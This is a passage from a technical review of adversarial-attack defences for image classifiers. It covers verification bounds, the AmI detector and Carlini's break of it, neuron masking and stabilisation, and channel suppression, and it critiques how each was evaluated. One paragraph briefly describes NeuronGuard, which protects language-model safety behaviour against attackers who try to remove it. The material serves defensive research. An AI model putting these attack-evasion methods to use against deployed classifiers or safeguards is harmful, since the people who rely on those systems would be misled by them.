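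A predicate defence could also compete on clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.94% on clean pictures, about 13 points below the best ordinary network. Part of that gap comes from architecture, but all 30 robust ImageNet networks still averaged 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same architecture. A predicate defence that matched the robustness of adversarial training and recovered a few of those points would be worth having.

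### When the label holds and the explanation doesn't

Robust accuracy counts only labels, so it misses attacks that change the explanation but not the label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that two pictures can look the same and get the same label but have very different attribution maps, the heatmaps that score how much each part of a picture contributed to the label. Brown and Kvinge attacked tools that measure how much a named concept matters to a classifier. They could make stripes seem unimportant for recognising zebras by slightly changing the example pictures that define the concept.

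The September 2026 version of VisionLogic is vulnerable through both the heatmaps it uses to choose the region that a predicate responds to and its thresholds, which are minimum values over training images. An attacker who could alter one of those images might lower a threshold far enough that the predicate is almost always true. The predicate would then hold under almost any attack, so the defender could learn nothing from its survival.

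A defender who wants stable explanations should fix the thresholds before testing, then report both how often an attack changes the label and how often it breaks a protected predicate without changing the label. Each measurement requires its own attack, because a search for one kind of failure can easily miss the other.

### Proving that a feature stays in range

The simplest proofs use interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Suppose a feature depends on two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The feature is

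$$z = \max(0,\ 5x_1 - 2x_2),$$

which is 2.2 on the clean picture. The first pixel can move the feature by at most 5 × 0.1 and the second by at most 2 × 0.1, so the feature stays within 0.7 of 2.2, between 1.5 and 2.9. A predicate with a threshold of 1 must stay on, whatever the attacker does.

In general, take a unit with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, and suppose each of its inputs stays within $r_i$ of a central value $m_i$. Before the activation function, the unit's output stays within

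$$\sum_i |w_i|\, r_i \quad \text{of} \quad b + \sum_i w_i m_i.$$

Applying this rule layer by layer gives a range for every feature in the final layer. The margin calculation from the previous section then shows whether those ranges guarantee that the label stays the same. Interval bounds can therefore prove both that the predicates hold and that the label follows from them.

The ranges computed by interval bounds can become too wide. Suppose the network first computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ from the same two pixels and then adds the results. The first number lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0 and 0.4, so interval bounds put the sum between 0.8 and 1.6. But the sum equals $2x_1$, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The computed range is too wide because the bounds allow $x_2$ to be 0.3 in one expression and 0.5 in the other. A predicate that requires the sum to exceed 0.9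 would always hold here, but interval bounds can't prove it. In a deep network, this excess width builds up over many layers.

Researchers such as Gowal and colleagues train networks to have tight bounds. One such network from 2020, listed on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, is provably robust on 32.24% of the test pictures and withstands AutoAttack on 32.64%, so proof and testing almost agree. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly, less than half the clean accuracy of the network that is most robust in testing.

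The fall and rise penalties could use the same idea. Instead of searching for an attacked picture at every step, training would push each supporting feature's lowest possible value above its limit and each rival feature's highest possible value below its limit. This would also avoid the regions where the hinge penalties give the training attack no gradient. Nobody seems to have tried this with VisionLogic's predicates, and it would probably reduce clean accuracy by a large amount.

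### Proofs that hold the neurons fixed

Neural activation patterns make the proof easier by adding the assumption that some neurons keep their state. Geng and colleagues add a neuron to a class's pattern if it is on in at least a chosen share of the class's training images, or off in at least that share. Lowering the share from 99% to 90% lets in more neurons, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images match it.

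The verifier then treats the state of each neuron in the pattern as fixed. This greatly reduces the computation, because a ReLU neuron with a known state is a linear function. For the digit 1, Geng and colleagues proved that every possible input matching the 99% pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any real image. They also proved that no input can match the 99% patterns of two digits at once. With the loosest patterns, however, they could construct an input that matched the patterns of any two digits they chose. A predicate defence would benefit from a similar check, since an image that satisfies the protected predicates of both fox and wolf would leave the label undecided.

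They also used patterns to extend proofs around individual images. They took seven MNIST images for which an attack was known to succeed and excluded every altered image that did not match the 99% pattern. The proofs then succeeded for all seven at a limit of 0.05, the largest used in a yearly verification competition, and for six of the seven at 0.3. The networks had four or six layers of 256 neurons.

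The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. With 90% patterns, three of seven pictures were verified at a limit of 0.12, ten times the smallest limit tried, though only against one rival class per picture. Much of that larger limit comes from the strictness of the pattern. On MNIST, 90% patterns matched only 3% to 14% of the test images of their own digit, so a correct proof may apply to few of the pictures a classifier will receive.

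*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* reduces this problem by removing neurons from a pattern one at a time, leaving each one out if the proof still works without it. The results below are for an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons.

| Digit | Neurons in the pattern | Test images matched | Estimated growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751, then 480 | 71.51%, then 98.78% | 10⁸ times |
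| 1 | 745, then 491 | 70.11%, then 98.59% | 10⁶ times |
| 4 | 712, then 506 | 75.24%, then 97.45% | 10⁹ times |

The growth in coverage is a more useful result than the volumes, which are rough estimates based on a box drawn around one central training image. Volume also exaggerates small differences in width. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box only 2.7% wider in every direction has about a billion times the volume.

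The shorter patterns still contain nearly half of the network's hidden neurons. If a proof for a handwritten digit requires about 500 neurons to hold their state, VisionLogic's handful of active predicates seems unlikely to be enough for a photograph of a fox.

The same work tried patterns as a defence on VGG-19, which was too large to verify. It estimated patterns from the 8,192 neurons in the network's fully connected layers, for five ImageNet classes, and generated 100 adversarial examples per picture with each of two attacks. The patterns rejected all of them. However, the attacks aimed only to change the label and did not try to match the pattern, so they did not test the weakness that feature adversaries exploit. The method for choosing neurons also selects for those whose state changes under the same two attacks, which partly ensured that the shorter patterns would succeed. Each pattern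 matched only about 40% of its class's training pictures, so a system that rejected everything else would also reject more than half of ordinary pictures.

### Which features a proof relies on

A proof about thousands of neurons is hard to check by eye. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, make such proofs easier to read by looking only at the final layer. They take the range the proof gives for each feature there and look for a small set of features that would let the proof succeed even if all the others had zero weight.

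Their method ranks each feature by the size of its weight difference times the largest size its value can reach. In the earlier example, the weight differences were 2, 1 and −3 and the features could reach at most 2.5, 1.8 and 0.4, so the scores are 5, 1.8 and 1.2. Feature 1 never falls below 1.5, so with that feature alone the margin is at least −1 + 3 = 2, and the short proof needs no other feature.

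A defender still needs bounds on the features other than feature 1, because the short list only explains a proof that already covers every feature. Protecting only VisionLogic's selected features isn't enough for the same reason.

Banerjee and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In ordinary networks, the proofs of robustness relied on parts of the image unrelated to the object. Adversarial training removed some of these. Networks trained for provable robustness relied on none of them but also ignored some meaningful parts. Combining the two kinds of training gave the most sensible results. If predicates are protected in an ordinary network, then, a proof could succeed by keeping a meaningless predicate unchanged.

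### The smallest set that has to stay fixed

Logic offers a more exact way to ask what a decision depends on. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, describe explanations as sets of inputs that guarantee the answer. For a picture $v$ that the classifier $\kappa$ assigns to class $c$, a set $X$ of pixels explains the answer within the limit $\epsilon$ if

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) \text{ and } \lVert x - v\rVert \le \epsilon \ \text{ imply } \ \kappa(x) = c,$$

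and no smaller part of $X$ would do. If the picture has no adversarial example within the limit, the explanation is the empty set, because the attacker can change every pixel and still fail. A larger explanation means that more of the picture has to stay as it is.

Fixing predicates instead of pixels gives a predicate defence a precise target, which is the smallest set of predicates such that every allowed picture on which they keep their values gets the right label. A minimal activation pattern is almost the same thing, but it covers a whole class instead of one picture. The size of the set would measure how much the defender has to protect. If the set were empty, the label would already be safe, and the predicates would need protection only if the explanation matters in its own right.

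Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that looking for a guarantee that covers every possible input is futile. A classifier with continuous inputs and more than one possible answer has a boundary, and a tiny change can always move an input next to it into another class. Predicates with thresholds have the same problem, because if a predicate is true of some pictures and false of others, some picture always lies just above its threshold. A defender can therefore prove that the predicate holds around particular pictures, but not around every picture.

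### How large a network can be

Exact proofs are hard because each ReLU neuron can be on or off. As *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) explains, a network with $n$ such neurons has up to $2^n$ activation patterns, and in the worst case a verifier must consider them all. Good verifiers rule out large groups at once, but networks with tens of thousands of neurons are still extremely difficult to verify.

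The activation-pattern proofs above reached 2,568 neurons, and VGG-19 was too large for such proofs in 2024. Verifiers that accept looser bounds can handle larger networks but fail to prove some true properties. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of a picture, works on ImageNet, but its guarantee is statistical and covers the averaged label, not the state of any predicate. No published proof appears to show that VisionLogic's predicates hold under attack in ResNet-50 or the other ImageNet networks it describes. For networks of that size, a defender has to test the predicates with adaptive attacks.

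## Does protecting the neurons behind a prediction stop attacks?

Researchers have tried protecting the neurons that a prediction should depend on, but not VisionLogic's predicates themselves. A neuron here is a single output at any layer, so the features are the neurons just before the final linear layer. Protecting neurons usually added one to three points of robust accuracy to networks that were already adversarially trained. On ordinary networks, a simple attack got past the protection every time.

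### Strengthening the neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) built AmI to detect attacks on VGG-Face, a network that recognises people in photographs. They argued that a correct answer should depend on features people can see, such as the shape of a nose, while an attack has to work through other neurons. If so, giving more weight to the neurons that respond to visible features should change the answer on an attacked picture but not on a normal one.

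To find the neurons for noses, the researchers replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. Some of these neurons also respond to other things, so the researchers then copied the original nose onto other faces and kept only the neurons that changed by no more than the median. They repeated this on ten photographs and did the same for the mouth and each eye. Each attribute ended up with fewer than 20 neurons in any layer, where layers had between 64 and 4,096 neurons.

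AmI runs every photograph through the original network and through a copy that rescales the neurons' values. In the copy, an attribute neuron with value $v$ becomes

$$v' = \epsilon v + \big(1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\big)\,v,$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation for the layer, $\epsilon$ is 1.15 (a scaling factor here, not the attack limit) and $\beta$ is 60. Any other neuron whose value is above the attribute neurons' mean $\mu$ shrinks to

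$$v' = e^{-(v-\mu)/(\alpha\sigma)}\,v, \qquad \alpha = 100.$$

If the two networks name different people, AmI flags the photograph as an attack.

These adjustments are mild. An attribute neuron three standard deviations above the minimum grows by a factor of 1.20, and a non-attribute neuron three standard deviations above the mean shrinks by 3%. AmI also crops the edges of the non-attribute neurons' activation maps in the pooling layers and stretches what remains back to full size, which may well disturb an attack more than the 3% reduction does.

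AmI detected 94% of attacked photographs on average across seven kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged 9.91% of normal ones. Strengthening the attribute neurons, the ones for eyes and noses, detected as few as 8% of one kind of attack on its own. Weakening the other neurons, which included cropping, detected at least 71% of every kind on its own. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from weakening the other neurons rather than from protecting the attribute neurons.

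The false alarms would be a problem in practice. If one photograph in 100 were an attack, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

### An attack that ignored the defence

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, answered the title's question with a one-word abstract, "No." He picked a wrong identity at random and altered the photograph until the original network gave that identity with high confidence. He checked only afterward whether AmI's copy gave the same wrong answer, and tried again if it didn't.

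This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected none of the final pictures. No pixel changed by more than 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Tao and colleagues had not published a limit, and Carlini learned of this one by asking them.

The 0% and the 94% can be reconciled. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI caught about 97% of attempts. But an attacker with a copy of the system can discard the failures in private and submit only the picture that works. An attacker without a copy would have to send the failures to the real system, which might notice them. Carlini expected that an attack designed against AmI would need far fewer attempts.

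The two networks share all their weights and differ only in the rescaling and cropping, so some confident errors in one will also appear in the other. The attacker needs only one of these shared errors, so the result doesn't show that Tao and colleagues chose the wrong neurons. A monitor that compares a network's answer with its predicates would have the same weakness.

### Changing one setting

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) could not reproduce AmI's detection rates with the published value of $\beta$. They matched the rates only by choosing $\beta$ separately for different attacks. In the table, a patch is a conspicuous pattern stuck onto the photograph, and "first" and "next" are two ways of choosing which wrong identity the attack targets.

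| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| One-step attack | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Repeated small steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't do this, because nobody knows in advance which attack is coming.

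Ma and Ye's 2025 follow-up, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, kept the method but lowered $\beta$ to 5, so an attribute neuron three standard deviations above the minimum grows by a factor of 1.60 instead of 1.20. They generated 6,705 pictures with Carlini's published code and sorted the results by whether the original network was right and whether AmI's copy agreed with it.

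| Original network | AmI's copy | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Disagrees | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Agrees | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 10 | 1,320 |
| Total | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With $\beta$ at 5, AmI caught every picture that fooled the original network, including the three it had missed at 60. Ma and Ye present this as a 100% detection rate. But that rate is weak evidence that AmI can recognize successful attacks, because it flagged nearly everything. The copy also disagreed with the original network on 4,948 of the 5,385 pictures (92%) that the network got right. Those pictures were failed attacks, not untouched photographs, so the 92% isn't quite a false-alarm rate.

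The two columns are also hard to compare because the original network was wrong on 13 pictures in one and 1,320 in the other, even though it doesn't depend on $\beta$. Ma and Ye don't explain the difference beyond the smaller total. They also didn't attack AmI again at the new setting, so an attacker who knew that setting might still get past it.

They found that AmI's answers on the same few photographs changed with the operating system and the software framework. They conclude that the idea is promising but too fragile for practical use, and they call for tests that count false alarms as well as missed attacks. Their call for such tests is sound, although they are wrong to suggest that Tao and colleagues ignored false alarms.

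*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), a more recent detector, removes neurons instead of rescaling them. It deletes each filter in the last convolutional layer in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. These changes follow different patterns in clean and attacked pictures, and Debbi reports high detection rates. The scores measure support for whatever class the network predicted, which is the wrong one after a successful attack. An attacker could search for pictures with a normal-looking pattern, much as Carlini searched for agreement.

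### Keeping only the predicted class's neurons

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, started from adversarially trained networks. Before designing a defence, they measured how a 50-step PGD attack changes the activations of each class's most important neurons in five such networks on CIFAR-10. On average, successful attacks lowered the activations of the true class's neurons by 33% and raised those of the wrongly predicted class's neurons by 33%. Activations of the remaining classes' neurons changed by less than 1%.

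The VisionLogic counts covered only ordinary networks. These results fill part of that gap by showing that both causes also appear in robust networks, in roughly equal amounts. When the attack failed to change the label, the true class's neurons lost even more, 48% on average, but the other classes' neurons did not gain on average. This suggests that weakening the true class's neurons is often not enough to change the label unless another class's neurons also rise. However, in two of the five networks, the other classes' neurons rose even when the attack failed.

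Their defence tries to block that rise. It needs to know which neurons matter to each class, and Kulkarni and Weng rank them in two ways. The leave-one-out ranking switches off neuron $j$ and measures the average fall in the score of class $c$ over pictures of that class:

$$I_{c,j} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in c}\big[F_c(x) - F_c^{(-j)}(x)\big].$$

If only averaging and the final linear layer come after the neuron, the leave-one-out score is the average of $W_{cj} z_j(x)$, the same contribution that VisionLogic uses to select features. The CLIP ranking is based on whether a neuron is most active on the pictures that CLIP matches most closely to the class's name. For 512 neurons, the leave-one-out ranking took 28 minutes and the CLIP ranking took 2.

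At test time, the network classifies each picture twice. The first pass gives a provisional label, and the second keeps the neurons most important to that label and sets the rest almost to zero. Kulkarni and Weng kept 50 of 512 or 640 neurons on CIFAR-10, and 750 of 2,048 on ImageNet.

The weakness is that the provisional label may already be wrong. In the invented fox and wolf network, raising feature 3 from 1 to 2 made wolf win by 8.2 to 8. A mask that keeps fox's two most important features, 1 and 2, would correct the error, and fox would win by 7 to 5.2. But the first pass labels the input "wolf", so the mask keeps features 1 and 3 instead. Wolf then wins by 7.6 to 5, and the defence has made the network more confident in the wrong answer.

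Kulkarni and Weng recognised this problem and added a little random noise to the picture in the first pass, hoping to make the provisional label harder to attack. They tested each part of the defence on a WideResNet trained with a variant of TRADES.

| Neurons kept | Noise in first pass | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| All | Yes | 56.19% | 56.14% |
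| 50 at random | Yes | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| 50 by CLIP ranking | No | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| 50 by CLIP ranking | Yes | 60.26% | 57.46% |
| 50 by leave-one-out | No | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 50 by leave-one-out | Yes | 59.61% | 57.88% |

A picture counts as robust in the last column only if it survives all nine attacks. Three of them target the defended network directly, and one of these three averages over the random noise. The other six target the undefended network and then pass the altered pictures to the defended one. These transferred attacks were usually the strongest, because a picture that fools the first pass also gets the wrong mask.

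Under AutoAttack, the masks without noise appear 2.4 to 2.8 points better than no defence, but all of that gain disappears under the nine attacks. With noise, a gain of 1.3 to 1.8 points remains. Random masks add nothing, so the choice of neurons matters. Why the noise matters is less clear, since noise alone doesn't make the network more accurate under attack.

The table's score of 57.88% for the leave-one-out version against all nine attacks together looks too high. In the detailed results, that version scored 57.32% under one of the nine alone, and its combined score can't be higher than that unless the runs used different noise. Its gain is probably no more than 1.2 points.

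Across all the networks tested, accuracy against the nine attacks rose by 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 to 0.9 on ImageNet. The smallest ImageNet gain is 28 more correct answers on 5,000 pictures. Clean accuracy fell by up to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, and by more on ImageNet with the CLIP ranking. The defence doubles the running time, which is a small increase for a test-time defence. Three earlier test-time defences that Kulkarni and Weng tested took 2 to 46 times as long as the plain network and changed worst-case accuracy by −0.4 to +0.5 points.

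Nine attacks are a serious test, but none seems to have targeted the noisy first pass on its own. An attacker could average over many noisy copies of a picture and look for a change that makes the provisional label wrong on nearly all of them. If that worked, the remaining gain might disappear.

### Training sensitive neurons to stay stable

A mask has to guess the label because it acts after the attack. Training avoids this, since the clean picture and its label are both available. The neuron-sensitivity method of Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the inventors of TRADES) takes this route. They define the sensitivity $s_m$ of neuron $m$ as the average amount by which its output changes under attack:

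$$s_m = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\lVert a_m(x') - a_m(x)\rVert_1}{n_m}\right].$$

Here $a_m(x)$ is the neuron's output on a clean picture $x$, and $x'$ is the attacked version of that picture. In a convolutional network, the output is a map of $n_m$ values. They selected the most sensitive 10% of neurons in each layer of an ordinary network, then trained the network on attacked pictures with an extra loss. This loss is the sum of the same differences over the selected neurons, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, they applied it to the last six of the 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16.

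| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean pictures | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| With logit pairing | 84.4% | 36.5% |
| With random neurons stabilised | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| With all neurons stabilised | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| With sensitive neurons stabilised | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Protecting the sensitive neurons gives a gain of 2.2 points, with slightly better clean accuracy. On 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 13.0%. Again, which neurons are chosen matters more than how many. Reselecting the sensitive neurons after every pass through the training data gave 39.4%, no better than keeping the original set. This suggests that the protected predicates can be chosen once, before training.

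The attack used only ten PGD steps, and a gain of this size can easily vanish under a longer attack, as happened with logit pairing. Two attacks that only query the network were less successful than PGD, which is weak evidence that the gain doesn't come from gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks aimed at different wrong classes disturb mostly the same neurons in early layers but different ones in late layers. A protected set near the output therefore has to cover every wrong class, because a set chosen from attacks towards "wolf" might miss the neurons that matter for "church".

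Removing the sensitive neurons damages the network, because the neurons that attackers exploit are largely the ones its accuracy depends on. When Zhang and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons in an ordinary VGG-16, the network lost nearly all its clean accuracy once the factor reached about 0.7. Scaling down the same number of other neurons had little effect. Suri and Evans measured sensitivity by how little a feature has to move before the label changes. Removing the most sensitive 20% of features lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3, while removing nearly half of the features, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

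*NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a way to train language models that keeps spreading the signals behind safe behaviour across more neurons, instead of guarding a fixed set. The argument is that an attacker must find and remove every copy of these signals, because the defence still works if enough of them survive. This argument carries over poorly to image classifiers, where the attacker changes the picture and can shift a thousand features slightly at once.

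Researchers have also applied stability penalties to models that first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the class. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports that successful attacks suddenly become much harder once the penalty on concept changes is strong enough, and calls targeted manipulation "computationally infeasible" beyond that point. Gradient masking could also produce this sudden change, so the claim needs to be tested with attacks that don't rely on the same gradients.

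### Why the gains differ

The three main defences differ in ways that explain much of the gap between their results.

| | Starting network | Attacker's knowledge of the defence | How the method chooses neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmI | Ordinary | None in the original tests; Carlini only checked the outcome | Fixed face attributes |
| Masking | Adversarially trained | Full, with nine attacks | The predicted class |
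| Stabilising | Ordinary, then trained on attacked pictures | Full, but with short attacks | Movement under attack during training |

The starting network probably matters most. Masking and stabilising each add a little robustness, but most of it comes from adversarial training. AmI did not start from an adversarially trained network, and it provided no protection once an attacker could check the outcome.

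Training penalties are easier than detectors or masks to test against an attacker who knows the defence. The penalty used for stabilising changes only the network's weights, so an ordinary PGD attack on the trained network already accounts for it. A detector or mask adds a separate step that the attack must be designed to handle.

AmI avoids the problem of the wrong label because every face has eyes, a nose and a mouth, so it can protect the same neurons for everyone. Foxes and churches have no such list of parts in common. VisionLogic's predicates belong to particular classes, so a defence that uses them at test time would have to rely on the network's first prediction, as masking does. Choosing the predicates from the true label during a test would leak the answer to the network, because keeping only the fox neurons would push almost any picture towards "fox".

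### Networks whose neurons are predicates

In a spiking neural network, a neuron adds up its input and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Every neuron is therefore a predicate that the network really uses, which makes these networks a more direct test of the idea than VisionLogic's descriptions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to stop attacks from flipping neurons by keeping their totals away from the threshold. For a neuron with total $V$ and threshold $V_{\text{th}}$, the penalty is

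$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - |V - V_{\text{th}}|\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the distance the neuron should keep. It resembles the fall and rise penalties, but it applies to every neuron on either side of the threshold, whichever class the neuron supports. It can also act on clean pictures, where those two penalties are often zero. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the neurons as well, so that a total near the threshold changes the chance of a 1 gradually.

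They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean pictures | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, guarded | 88.79% | 11.67% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 91.32% | 21.15% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial, guarded | 88.16% | 42.52% | 20.11% |
| Adversarial with a smoothness penalty | 91.44% | 23.90% | 14.18% |
| The same, guarded | 87.33% | 54.59% | 33.13% |

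Guarding the thresholds of an ordinary network does almost nothing against the longer attack. With adversarial training, the gains are much larger than those from masking or stabilising. However, the baseline was weak because its training attack took only two steps with a limit of 2/255. Accuracy was still falling between 20 and 40 attack steps, so an even longer attack might reduce the gains further.

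In a separate test on CIFAR-100, almost all the benefit against the strongest attack, 40 steps of PGD, came from the noise rather than from keeping neurons away from their thresholds. The network trained adversarially with the smoothness penalty had 6.9% accuracy under this attack. Adding only the threshold penalty reduced that to 6.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points. Adding only the noise raised accuracy under attack to 9.1%, and adding both raised it to 9.3%.

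The attacks may also have been too weak. Both training and attacks replace the hard threshold with a smooth substitute, which is steepest near the threshold. Pushing neurons away from the threshold moves them to where the substitute is nearly flat, so the attacker's gradient shrinks even if the network is no safer. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the same substitute used in training can give a false sense of security, and recommends trying several until one succeeds. Wang and colleagues tested stronger versions of PGD and averaged over the noise, and their method stayed ahead of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, with 7.53% against 3.62%. But their main results don't come from trying several substitutes, which is the most important check for a defence built around thresholds.

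## Does suppressing or flagging new activations stop attacks?

Protecting the correct class's neurons doesn't stop an attack from switching on the neurons of rival classes. Some defenses therefore weaken suspicious activations inside the network, while others leave the network unchanged and flag the input. In other researchers' tests on adversarially trained networks, weakening activations added at most a point or two of robust accuracy, and the two best-known methods did slightly worse than adversarial training alone. Flagging can raise false alarms, because a new activation often means only that the picture is unusual.

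### Channels that attacked pictures switch on

The last block of a convolutional network produces channels, each a small map of how strongly one detector responds at each place in the picture. Averaging a map gives one feature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compared the 512 channels of a ResNet-18 on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. It counted a channel as active if its average was above 1% of the largest average in that picture, so "active" is a predicate whose threshold varies from picture to picture.

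In an ordinary network, PGD attacks made activations stronger and spread them more evenly across channels. Channels that rarely activated on clean images of a class activated often under attack, and the channels that activated most on clean images did so less often. Adversarial training brought activation strength close to normal. It also narrowed the difference between clean and attacked images in how often channels activated, but about 150 rarely used channels were still more active under attack.

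Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) is meant to suppress those channels. It adds a small extra classifier after a chosen block. If $a_k$ is the average of channel $k$ and $M_{kc}$ is the extra classifier's weight from that channel to class $c$, the score for class $c$ is $\sum_k M_{kc}\, a_k$. The module then multiplies the map of each channel $k$ by $M_{ky}$ and passes the result on, where $y$ is the true label during training and the extra classifier's predicted class at test time. Channels that matter little to class $y$ have weights near zero, so this scaling almost removes them.

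With $S$ modules, the training loss on an attacked picture $x'$ is

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L^{(s)}_{\text{CAS}}(x', y),$$

where each added term is the cross-entropy loss of one module's classifier. These are the ResNet-18 results of Bai and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. C&W is an attack that works on the margin directly.

| Training | Clean pictures | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
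|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% | 41.90% |
| The same, with CAS | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% | 44.74% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 52.80% | 50.90% | 47.46% |
| The same, with CAS | 85.83% | 55.99% | 67.17% | 48.38% |

CAS appears to improve everything, including clean accuracy. But the network's 67.17% accuracy under C&W should have been a warning, because a one-step attack lowered accuracy further, to 65.21%, and AutoAttack left it 19 points lower than C&W did. Bai and colleagues attribute the C&W result to wider margins between classes, but gradient masking explains it at least as well.

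The AutoAttack gains also depend on when training stops. A network's robustness often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls as the network overfits. At each network's best point, CAS added 0.8 points to adversarial training and 0.1 to TRADES. Most of the 2.8-point gain in the table therefore came from slowing a decline that a defender could avoid by stopping earlier.

### The wrong label picks the wrong channels

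Like the masks of Kulkarni and Weng, CAS has to guess the label first. The earlier attack on the invented fox and wolf network raised feature 3 from 1 to 2. If a CAS module with the same weights and biases as the final layer guessed "fox" here, it would happen to restore the features' clean values exactly, and the network would predict fox again. A guess of "wolf" would instead increase wolf's lead from 0.2 to about 3.2.

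The network is always trained on the first situation, but an attacker creates the second. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested attacks aimed at the module. They trained their own CAS network, ran 100 steps of PGD against it, and varied how much weight the attack gave to the module's label.

| Target of the attack | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.73% |
| Final label only | 88.24% |
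| Final label, plus the modules with a weight of 2 | 50.62% |
| One module only | 43.22% |

Plain adversarial training reached 44.72% under the same attack. An attack on the final label alone made the network more accurate than it was on clean pictures, so the attack's gradients were pointing in a useless direction. This is probably because choosing the predicted class is a discrete step with no gradient, so the attack couldn't account for how a different provisional label would change every channel. Testing with the combined attack, which resembles the one Bai and colleagues used, would have shown a gain of six points when there was actually a loss of 1.5.

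Bai and colleagues had also attacked the module separately and measured 47.99% accuracy under a 20-step attack, against 46.50% for plain adversarial training. The two groups therefore disagree about whether CAS slightly helps or hurts, but both results are inconsistent with the larger gains.

### Hedging between two labels

Yan and colleagues designed their own method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), to be less dependent on a single guess. A small classifier again makes a provisional prediction, but CIFS takes its two highest-scoring classes. It computes the relevance $g_k$ of each channel, which is how fast the sum of those two scores rises when channel $k$ becomes more active, and multiplies the channel by

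$$m_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}.$$

A channel that counts against both classes gets a multiplier near zero. Yan and colleagues use two classes because an attacked network often still ranks the correct class second. Under 20 steps of PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.62% of images and in the top two for 71.71%.

This corrected some wrong predictions. When the attack targeted only the provisional prediction, that prediction was right for 48.72% of pictures and the final label was right for 54.96%. With one class instead of two, both figures were 47.24%, so the final layer never corrected a wrong provisional prediction. An attack that targeted both predictions reduced the two-class version's accuracy to 51.23%.

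The CIFS results also give a rough estimate of how much blocking new activations helps on its own. Switching off only the channels that count against the two classes raised accuracy from 46.64% to 49.87%. This was about 70% of the gain from the full version, which also favours the most helpful channels and reached 51.23%.

However, these figures also come from the end of training. Under 100 steps of PGD, CIFS raised the final ResNet-18's accuracy from 44.72% to 48.70%, but only from 49.47% to 49.76% when each network was tested at its best point in training. For a larger WideResNet, the best plain network beat the best CIFS network by two points. Combining CIFS with TRADES lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%.

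### Repairing activations instead of removing them

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) argues against suppressing suspicious activations. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that fragile patterns help to predict the class, a network that discards every suspicious activation also discards useful evidence. The paper's method, FSR, splits the activations into a trustworthy part and a suspicious part, then tries to repair the suspicious part.

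A small network gives every value in the block's output $f$ a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, separately for each channel and each place. The trustworthy part is $f^+ = m f$ and the suspicious part is $f^- = (1-m) f$. To learn the mask, an extra classifier $p$ tries to recognise the right class $y$ from the trustworthy part and the most likely wrong class $y'$ from the suspicious part:

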